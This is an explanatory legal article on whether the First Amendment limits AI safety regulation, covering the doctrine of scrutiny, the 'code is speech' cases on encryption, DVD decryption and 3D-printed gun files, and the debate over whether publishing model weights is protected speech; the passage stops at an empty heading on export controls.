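# Free speech and religious liberty challenges to AI safety regulation

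## How a constitutional challenge to an AI law works

In the United States, a person or company that believes a law violates the Constitution can ask a court to block its enforcement. AI developers and their allies have begun to bring such suits against AI safety laws. Many of the suits rely on the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech" or prohibiting the free exercise of religion. The amendment applies to the states as well as Congress, and most of the AI laws in dispute are state laws. Courts decide a speech claim by working through a fairly settled series of questions, set out below. Religious claims have their own tests.

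An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a large mathematical function. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts text or other data well. Further training shapes how it responds to requests. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run, copy or alter the model. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others post the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A model's outputs are whatever it produces in use, such as an essay, a picture, a computer program or an answer to a question about chemistry.

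Safety rules apply at different points in this process. Some limit outputs, like Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake sexual images of people. Some require disclosure, like California's Assembly Bill 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Some limit the release of weights, like the Commerce Department's January 2025 export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it dropped that May. Others would require approval before training or release, like the licensing scheme Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023.

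Challengers also attack AI laws on grounds that don't depend on speech or religion, any of which can defeat a law by itself. They argue that federal law preempts the state law, that it burdens interstate commerce, that it is too vague, or that it takes trade secrets without compensation. *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, reports the trade-secrets claim in the suit over California's training-data law.

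Suppose, for example, that a state requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer does not need a permit and does not have to publish anything.

### Who may sue

Federal courts hear only real disputes, so a challenger must show standing, meaning an injury that the law causes and a ruling could remedy. The challenger does not have to break the law first. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who used only talk therapy, challenged a state ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts let the suit proceed because Chiles had spoken in ways that the law now forbade, wanted to continue, and faced a "credible threat" of enforcement. The Supreme Court agreed, noting that Colorado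 had fought the case through three courts and still would not promise to leave Chiles alone.

A company with a model above the threshold would easily have standing to sue, since it must either pay for the tests or risk a penalty, but a student with a small model would not, because the law does not injure them.

### Speech or conduct

A First Amendment challenge raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Coverage is whether the amendment applies to an activity at all. Protection is whether, if it applies, it invalidates the particular law. A judge may well hold that publishing software is speech and still uphold a restriction on it, so a ruling that "code is speech" does not by itself decide whether the law is constitutional.

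Governments often argue at the first question that their law regulates conduct, not speech. Colorado called talk therapy a treatment, but in *Chiles* the Supreme Court voted eight to one to reject that label and the argument that the law mostly regulates conduct. The majority looked at whether the law regulated speech in the case at hand, and Chiles only spoke. The conduct argument still works when the speech is bound up with a separately unlawful act, as with an offer to sell contraband, or when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires is valid even when it stops a protester from burning a flag.

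Some categories of speech have also traditionally fallen outside the First Amendment's protection. The U.S. Supreme Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to crime among them in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. These categories matter most for laws about AI outputs, since models can be made to produce some of this speech.

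The state would argue that the testing rule regulates laboratory work. The developer would argue that releasing a model is a kind of publishing, which the rule delays until the tests are done. If the state is right, the First Amendment has little bearing on the case. If release is conduct with an expressive element, the court applies an intermediate level of scrutiny. If release is pure speech, the court asks whether the rule regulates it based on content, and may also treat the rule as a prior restraint, meaning one that stops speech before publication.

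### Whether the law depends on content

A content-based law applies to speech because of what it says. A law is content-based on its face if it names a subject or message, and content-based in its justification if the government cannot explain it without referring to the message. A viewpoint-based law goes further by favouring one opinion on a subject over another. Colorado's counselling law, for example, allowed a counsellor to support a young client through a gender transition but not to help another client who hoped to avoid one.

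A law can also survive a challenge if the government has a good enough reason for it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, and the company argued that this silenced its users. According to The Florida Bar's *2025 First Amendment Seminar Guide* (2025), the Supreme Court found in *TikTok v. Garland* that the government's reason, keeping Americans' personal data from China, was unrelated to the content of speech. The Court therefore applied the middle level of review and upheld the law.

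The testing rule looks content-neutral because its compute threshold measures only the amount of computation. That could change if the state required tests for "misinformation" or "bias", because a judge would have to look at what the model says to know whether the developer had complied. Challengers may also point to exemptions. In its suit against California's training-data law, Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the exemptions for security and defence systems make the law content-based. The Institute for Law & AI finds this argument weak because an exemption based on a system's purpose is not obviously based on its message. The same reply would apply to a testing rule that exempted military models.

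### The three levels of scrutiny

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court counted only one First Amendment case in which it had held that a law triggered this test and passed it. That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), on material support for foreign terrorist groups, where the justices deferred to the executive on national security. Lower courts have upheld laws under the test more often. *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, the legal scholar Adam Winkler's census of published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003, found that 22% of speech restrictions survived. His *Free Speech Federalism* (2009) reported that courts upheld 56% of federal speech laws, 24% of state laws and 3% of local ones. Most AI laws are state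 laws, so these rates suggest that they would usually fail strict scrutiny. Both studies predate *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Court widened the class of content-based laws, so their rates may no longer hold.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. For laws aimed at conduct, the usual version comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under the O'Brien test a law stands if

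1. the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression; and
4. the incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

Courts do not apply even this standard uniformly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes reviewed laws of this kind under a standard close to rational basis, the weakest level of review.

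The strictness of intermediate scrutiny in practice has changed over time. Valeska's *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (2026) examined 434 federal appeals from 2006 to 2025 and found that challengers won 40% of them, compared with roughly 27% in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. In Valeska's sample, challengers won 35% of cases against content-neutral laws and 55% of commercial speech cases, which have their own version of the test (*Central Hudson*). Many disputes over mandatory AI disclosures will be commercial speech cases. Valeska counted any relief for the challenger as a win, and concedes that a different mix of cases might explain part of the rise.

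Rational-basis review is the minimum test every law must meet. A law passes if a judge can conceive of any reasonable set of facts that would justify it. *The Canon of Rational Basis Review* (2018) gathers the standard descriptions of this test, in which the challenger's burden is "essentially insurmountable" and success "rare". There are exceptions, but a government whose law is reviewed at this level can expect to win. Colorado won at this level in the lower courts, but lost its advantage when the Supreme Court required stricter review.

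If a court thinks the testing rule involves speech at all, it would most likely apply the O'Brien test. Based on Valeska's figure for content-neutral laws, the rule would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving. This is only a rough guide, because the category ranges from rules about standing on road medians to the regulation of mass media.

### Who must prove what

The challenger must first show that the law burdens speech covered by the First Amendment. If strict or intermediate scrutiny applies, the government must then prove that the law satisfies that standard, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. Under rational-basis review, the challenger carries the burden throughout, and the government need not offer any evidence.

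Proof requires a factual record. In one of the appeals that Valeska describes, Oklahoma City had banned standing or sitting on many road medians and defended the ban as a safety measure. The city could not identify any accident or injury involving a pedestrian on a median, or explain why narrower limits would fail, and it lost. Defenders of the testing rule would want evidence that models above the threshold pose risks that smaller ones do not, that the tests detect those risks, and that testing after release would come too late. The last point matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

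In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court said that under intermediate scrutiny a state need not choose the least restrictive means or address every source of the harm. A law whose threshold misses some dangerous small models would therefore probably survive intermediate scrutiny, though it could fail strict scrutiny. Valeska reads *Paxton* and the TikTok decision as signs that intermediate scrutiny may be growing more lenient again.

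### What the court can order

Most challengers first ask for a preliminary injunction, which pauses the law while the case continues. They must show that they will probably win, that they will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour a pause. A request can fail on any of these, so readers can learn little about the First Amendment from the result alone.

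Two rulings from the summer of 2026 refused to pause state laws but differ in how much evidence they give about the merits. In Minnesota, a judge refused to pause the state's nudification ban, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office presented the order as a victory for the law in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue, and the judge took the delay as a sign that it feared no irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, as MLex noted in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), so his order is hardly any evidence about the merits. The California order is some evidence, because Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, found that TikTok, Meta and Google had not shown that the state's limits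 on personalised feeds probably infringed their speech rights.

At the preliminary injunction stage, even a ruling on the merits is only a prediction of who will win. The judge works quickly, before the parties have exchanged documents or cross-examined experts, and can reach the opposite conclusion after a trial. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend California's training-data law but added that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) report in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* inaccurately describes that order as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. Sometimes a law stops without any ruling on its validity. Colorado's broad AI law was paused after xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a delay because legislators might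 rewrite it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Supreme Court cases *Chiles* and *Paxton* also arose from requests for preliminary injunctions, but what the justices said in them about the level of scrutiny binds every lower court.

A challenger must also choose between a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general, and an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use against one party. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge and conceded that Colorado's ban had valid uses, such as against physical techniques. A facial challenger under the First Amendment must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep", a standard *Paxton* quotes from an earlier case. This requires identifying the law's full range of applications, including those nobody has yet complained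 about. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent back two challenges to social media laws because the lower courts had not considered that full range. *Fact and Fiction About Facial Challenges* (Fallon, 2011) surveyed six of the Court's terms and found that facial challenges are more common than the justices suggest.

A court that rules for a challenger may block enforcement of the law only against that challenger. In September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated campaign material against a former state lawmaker and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). Such an order leaves the law in force for people who did not sue. These orders have become more common since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy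 for everyone.

A facial challenge to the testing rule would have to account for all the models the rule covers. Many of those would be commercial services whose developers run safety tests anyway, so the rule restricts little or none of their speech. An academic group that wants to publish the weights of a large model and cannot afford the tests would have a better case, but it would probably do best to bring an as-applied challenge, for itself alone.

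## Software code as speech: the encryption, DVD and 3D-printed gun cases

Challengers who argue that a rule on AI models restricts speech often start from the slogan "code is speech". It dates from the 1990s, when programmers sued over federal limits on publishing encryption software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took part in that dispute, and in 2026 invoked the same principle against the Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Federal appeals courts have accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but none has held that it shields all code from regulation. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026), writing for one of those courts, reread the early cases and found "a more complicated landscape" than the slogan implies.

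These rulings come from the regional courts of appeals, called circuits. A circuit's ruling binds trial courts only in its own group of states, and the Supreme Court has never decided when the First Amendment covers code. Most of the cases also depend on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Very few people can read object code easily.

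### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armed forces have long relied on it, and in the 1990s the government controlled exports of encryption software on national security grounds. Under the rules that Chief Judge Martin reviewed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an exporter needed a licence to send most such software anywhere except Canada. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreign visitors out, but the same program printed on paper needed no licence. Officials decided each application case by case, according to the legal digest Internet Library.

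Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran into these controls in 1992. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, described it in an academic paper and written it as two programs in C. He wanted to present the work to other scientists, so he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

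Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, held that encryption software counts as expression when it is in source code and "as employed by those in the field of cryptography". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes her comparison of source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. She relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them, and check one another's work. The rules made scientists get permission before publishing such expression and lacked the procedural safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech needs, so Fletcher held that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

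Judge Fletcher took no view on whether object code could be speech, because the parties had offered no evidence that anyone uses it to express ideas. She also stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes. Her holdings concerned a licensing scheme and did not settle how closely a court should review an ordinary ban on distributing a program. Her panel also disagreed about what source code is. Judge Bright, who joined her, observed that source code also controls computers and is not protected in that respect. Judge Nelson, in dissent, called it "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages.

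The opinion stood for less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing, and that September Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered one before a larger group of the court's judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, the Commerce Department amended the export rules so that people could post freely available encryption source code after notifying the government. The change left the judges no live dispute to resolve, so the larger group never ruled. Fletcher's opinion therefore binds no court, although judges still read it for its reasoning.

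The same rule change also affected the case of Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to export controls. It cleared a chapter of his textbook for export on paper but warned that an electronic edition would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that what source code does matters more than what it expresses.

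A unanimous panel of the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He wrote that code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. For that stage he pointed to intermediate scrutiny and the O'Brien test, which requires the government to show that the harms it fears are real and that its rule will relieve them. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but he found that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case.

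Martin then sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could still challenge the rules as amended. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* quotes one of Junger's lawyers calling the decision "a great day for programmers". Junger had won on whether the First Amendment covers source code, and that holding still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But Martin did not strike down any export rule, and the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

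### The DVD decryption program

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, carried the analysis through to a result in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Film studios began selling movies on DVD in 1997, scrambling the discs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits trafficking in technology designed to break such protections. The next year Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. He apparently wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player. The resulting program, DeCSS, let anyone copy a film from a disc to a computer with almost no loss of quality.

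Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website and included the program's source code and object code. He later explained that his readers expected to see the evidence. Eight film studios sued, and after a trial Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to other sites that offered it. Corley appealed, arguing that code is speech and deserves full protection.

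Judge Jon Newman, who wrote for the Second Circuit, agreed with the premise. He reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros is still a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. Instructions count as speech if a person can learn something from them, whether or not a computer can also run them. Newman also thought protection depended on whom the programmer was addressing. His court had earlier denied protection to software that told currency traders when to buy and sell, because its makers had urged customers to obey it without thinking. He took that case to mean that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech and that messages to a program's user only sometimes are. Corley's article raised a third possibility, that programmers might address other programmers, and Newman treated both source code and object code as speech when written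 for that audience.

Newman rejected the conclusion Corley drew from this. Corley's lawyers had compared code to a blueprint, which the government could not ban just because someone might build from it. Newman replied that a blueprint does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas a program can take effect after a single click. He therefore treated code as having a speech component, meaning the information it conveys to a reader, and a nonspeech component, meaning what it makes a computer do. He also adopted Kaplan's answer to the objection that the harm comes from a program's users, not its publisher. Kaplan had written that once a program for breaking locks is online, someone will certainly use it, and every recipient can pass on perfect copies.

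That division determined the level of scrutiny. The act applied to DeCSS only because the program could unlock DVDs, so Newman classed the ban as content-neutral. He compared it to a law against trafficking in skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be no less neutral if some of the keys carried a slogan. Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban served a substantial interest, unrelated to suppressing ideas, in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films. Although Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS to gain unauthorised access, this level of review did not require it to. Corley's side had also not proposed a less restrictive way to stop a program from spreading around the world instantly.

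The ban on links was a harder question because a link also leads to whatever else is on the page. Kaplan had allowed the ban only on clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was there, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked in order to spread it. Newman upheld the order without deciding whether the First Amendment requires a test that strict.

Newman's opinion contains some tension. He counted code as speech partly because a prose description is a poor substitute for it when programmers exchange ideas, yet he upheld an order that left Corley with little but description. The text of a short program like DeCSS both explains the method and carries it out, so banning the program also bans the most precise explanation of the method. Newman acknowledged that judges had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives", impairing some communication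 or tolerating some decryption, and he left that choice to Congress.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

The files in the gun cases are less like prose than DeCSS was. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, designs firearms that people can make at home. In 2012 it began posting files for 3D-printing gun parts. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department told the company that posting the files might amount to exporting weapons data without approval. The company took them down and applied for permission. About two years later, officials refused to exempt most of the files, and the company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction.

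The Fifth Circuit refused Defense Distributed an injunction in 2016 and took "no position" on whether the files were speech. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) compared the harm from a mistake in either direction. If the court wrongly refused the injunction, the company would lose its right to publish until the case ended. If it wrongly granted one, the company would post new files, foreign websites would copy them, and they would stay online "essentially forever", even if the government later won the case. Davis knew that websites such as the Pirate Bay already carried the original files, but the company had said it would release more.

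Judge Jones, dissenting, pointed out that the files were lawful and unclassified, and that in nearly forty years the State Department had never enforced its export rules against an internet posting. She considered the rule both content-based and a prior restraint, which would make intermediate scrutiny the wrong test. Her view shows that the approach in *Corley* is open to dispute when a law singles out information about a subject, in this case weapons. The majority did not address that point, so the ruling is evidence about how judges handle irreversible releases but gives little guidance on whether the files are speech. Davis's reasoning about files that cannot be taken back once posted would apply equally to downloadable model weights.

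The State Department later settled. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) recounts how the dispute then moved to New Jersey. In 2018 the state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing gun files for New Jersey residents. The legislature then made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company sued over both measures. After years of argument about whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, it stayed in New Jersey.

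In February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the suit. Judge Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code but held that judges may not assume it does. A challenger must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" falls outside the amendment. She told judges to consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is addressing whom, and what, if anything, it communicates.

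Krause thought Martin's comparison to a musical score was a poor one because people have no purely functional use for a score. She borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who said that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. She reasoned that if every program were speech just because it could inform someone, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be suspect too. The company had also argued that its files were speech because they were "information." Krause compared them to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical products, like compasses.

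The company lost because its complaint contained too few facts. It listed file formats and mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator and other guns, but did not identify which files could program a printer. The judges could not rule out that some were histories of the pistol, which the New Jersey law does not restrict. The company also called every file an expression of "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" but did not explain what ideas the files conveyed or to whom. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add these details, and it had declined.

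Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the ruling. Everytown, a gun control group that had supported New Jersey in the case, reads it as confirmation that states may restrict gun files. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the outcome, because Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law would pass any level of scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is closer to the opinion. It reports that the decision improves technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection if judges find their code expressive.

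Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, function affects how closely a court reviews the law, while in the Third it can keep the First Amendment out of the case from the start. Under Martin's approach in the Sixth Circuit, the government has to justify its rule with evidence once the challenger has shown that the code communicates something to programmers. Under Krause's approach in the Third, a challenger whose complaint lacks detail can lose before the government has to justify anything.

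The petition may not produce an answer, because it also raises the question of whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas, and the justices could take up that question alone. According to the docket of the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response. By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

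### How far "code is speech" goes

Under these rulings, First Amendment coverage is fairly easy to win for code that people read. A scientist who publishes source code for colleagues would probably establish coverage in any of these courts, including Krause's. Coverage is much less certain for a file that people only run. Newman presumed that even object code is speech between programmers, Fletcher left the matter open, and Krause would require facts about how people use it.

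When the First Amendment covers the code, a law aimed at what the code does will usually face intermediate scrutiny, and the government has a good chance of winning. That conclusion rests on few cases. Martin named the test without applying it, and *Corley* is the only one of these appeals in which the judges applied it. The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in 2022 in *Green v. Department of Justice*, when a security researcher wanted to publish code for getting round digital locks. *Corley* and *Green* both concerned copyright, where the harm from copying was easy to see. A government claiming a more speculative harm would find it harder to offer the proof that Martin required.

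In popular use, the slogan "code is speech" blurs the difference between whether the First Amendment applies to code and whether it bars a particular regulation of code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more careful and accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation. It objects to the controls on Anthropic's models largely on the grounds that they were arbitrary and singled out one company.

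Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how much depends on the wording of a law. A criminal who sends it to a company's computers is communicating with machines and could not claim coverage under *Corley* or Krause's test. If a state banned distributing working ransomware to anyone, a researcher who published the source code for other researchers could claim coverage, but the state would probably win under intermediate scrutiny, especially if it exempted research. A ban on articles that explain how ransomware works would be content-based and would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. If the state required researchers to get an official's permission before publishing any security software, and set no firm limits on when the official could refuse, the researchers could make the argument that persuaded Fletcher in Bernstein's case.

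## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

The encryption and gun-file cases concerned files that people had written or designed, whereas a computer produces model weights during training. A judge who accepts that source code is speech could still regard publishing weights as more like handing over a machine than speaking. On that view, the First Amendment would have little bearing on a rule against releasing weights, and the government would need only a rational basis for it. None of the appeals rulings on code involved weights, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unclear.

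### Arguments for protection

Advocates of open models set out the speech argument in early 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for public comment on open-weight models. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours open models, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, gave fuller reasons. It accepted that weights differ from source code in a way that might prove important, because nobody can comprehend weights directly and the judges in the encryption cases had relied on the fact that programmers read code. But it called weights "arguably more expressive than encryption software code", since they reflect the patterns in a vast body of human writing or imagery. A person can "read" them by running the model with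 inference software, which produces essays, pictures or explanations.

Vinyl records show the appeal of this argument. A state could not ban a record just because people can't read its grooves and need a machine to play it. The comparison is imperfect because a record holds a performance that a musician chose to give, while a weights file holds no particular essay until a user asks for one.

Advocates also treat weights as published information. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers who download a model can examine its internals, alter it and measure what changes, which they cannot do through a chat window. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, stresses that outsiders who can examine a model can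 also find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The letter makes no First Amendment claim, and usefulness to researchers does not make something speech, since microscopes are useful to them too.

Another argument for protection would apply even if weights are not speech. EFF contends that freedom of expression requires access to software tools such as large language models. Courts have sometimes protected the means of speaking as well as the speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a handful of newspapers, although ink and paper are not themselves speech.

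An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, goes furthest by presenting language models as "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from. Rules on the models themselves would then be subject to strict scrutiny. The essay calls this point contestable. The argument would also be hard to extend to a model that predicts protein shapes, even though its weights are the same kind of file.

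### Arguments against protection

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) replied to a joint comment led by CDT and Mozilla. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer sees only a list of numbers in the weights. He reasons that code is speech when people use it to communicate with one another, but that people send each other weights so that a computer can run the model, not to exchange ideas.

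Rozenshtein disputes the claim that weights must be speech because people learn from them. He uses an analogy from Orin Kerr that Judge Krause also used in the gun-file case. Handing over a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

Trevino and Nikolich reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* (2026). They describe weights as mainly functional and regard sharing them as conduct, but accept that people may have a right to receive a model's outputs. Rozenshtein also points readers to a draft analysis of the issue by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield.

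This position leaves much of AI research protected. Mark and Scher favour government approval of dangerous models, but in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they think the First Amendment probably covers training and inference algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architectural plans are expressive while its lift shafts and foundations are purely functional. If they are right, a restriction on weights alone is much easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that also covers papers explaining how to train a similar model.

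### Interpretability, compiled code and the rights of recipients

Interpretability researchers study what trained networks compute, and they have found internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Their progress weakens the objection that nobody can read weights, and Judge Martin's comparison of source code to a musical score shows that this objection was never decisive. Rozenshtein accepts that experts can learn something from weights through sophisticated computational analysis.

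Researchers can learn from model weights without receiving a message through them, just as a geologist can learn from a rock without its supplier having said anything. The facts that interpretability researchers uncover are mostly ones that no one put into the weights to tell anyone. The argument for First Amendment coverage is stronger when researchers exchange weights as part of a scientific conversation. Suppose a university group trains a model with a deliberate hidden flaw and publishes it so that colleagues can test their methods for finding such flaws. The file is then the group's demonstration, much as Bernstein's program was his.

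The comparison of weights to object code, which opponents of First Amendment coverage often make, supports them less than they suppose. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit found it unprotected. In *Corley*, Judge Newman treated object code as speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other.

The comparison with object code also overstates the case for protecting weights. Object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, so it has a person's expression behind it, while weights have no human-written original. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes a related argument that copyright may not protect weights because no human directly authors them. The paper leaves the First Amendment aside, noting that free speech law may require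 a different degree of human control than copyright does.

Some developers come closer to being authors of their models. A person who wants a model with a particular outlook can collect texts that express it and keep training until the outputs match. A campaigner who publishes such a model to make a political point has a stronger First Amendment claim than a company that publishes a general-purpose one. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to someone who distributes weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

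The rights of recipients are the hardest point for opponents of First Amendment protection to answer. The Supreme Court has held that people have a right to receive information and ideas, and CDT relies on those rulings to argue that the First Amendment applies even if the developer is not speaking. Rozenshtein concedes part of this argument, writing that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even though the game's executable file is not itself protected. But he argues that most people use models over the internet and so do not need the weights.

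The argument that hosted access is enough was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Vagle reports that open-weight models are quickly becoming more popular in the United States. Hosted access also does little for a researcher who wants to study a model's internals, or for a writer whose provider refuses to handle a subject. And governments can restrict hosted models too, as one did in June 2026. Still, a right to receive ideas does not guarantee the most convenient form of access, and a judge could find that hosted services are enough for most users.

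A court following Krause would probably not presume that uploading weights is speech. It would ask who published the file, for whom, and what they used it to communicate. The university group above could answer those questions, but a company offering a general-purpose model to business customers would struggle to answer them. The company would do better to argue that its customers have a right to use the model.

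### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Legislators and their critics argued over these points in 2024, after the California senate passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered developers of models that were trained with very large amounts of computation or had equivalent capabilities. It required them to take precautions against dangerous use unless they certified that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme hazards, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Developers cannot enforce such precautions on people who have downloaded the weights, so in practice they could release the weights only of models they could certify.

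Critics of SB 1047 objected that weights are a kind of code and therefore speech, and that the bill censored what models could output. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, whose writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, called the free speech objection "quite weak". It pointed out that no human writes weights, and that leading interpretability experts had needed months and large computing resources to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. It treated the bill as a restriction on what weights do, of the kind that courts have upheld even for source code.

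The group also argued that the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny, because preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest and the bill left developers free to publish any model they could certify. They thought a rule could lawfully keep a model off the market even if the reason was that nobody yet knew how to make it resist misuse. They accepted that some versions of such a rule would fail intermediate scrutiny, for example if officials rejected certificates without reading them or set standards that no model could meet.

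Their fallback argument is weaker. They wrote that even if weights or outputs were expressive, the hazards in the bill would almost certainly fall into a category that governments may restrict, such as speech integral to crime or material help to terrorists. But those categories usually depend on a connection to a particular crime or group, and a developer who posts weights publicly has no such connection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no court ruled on either side's view.

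### Export controls on weights

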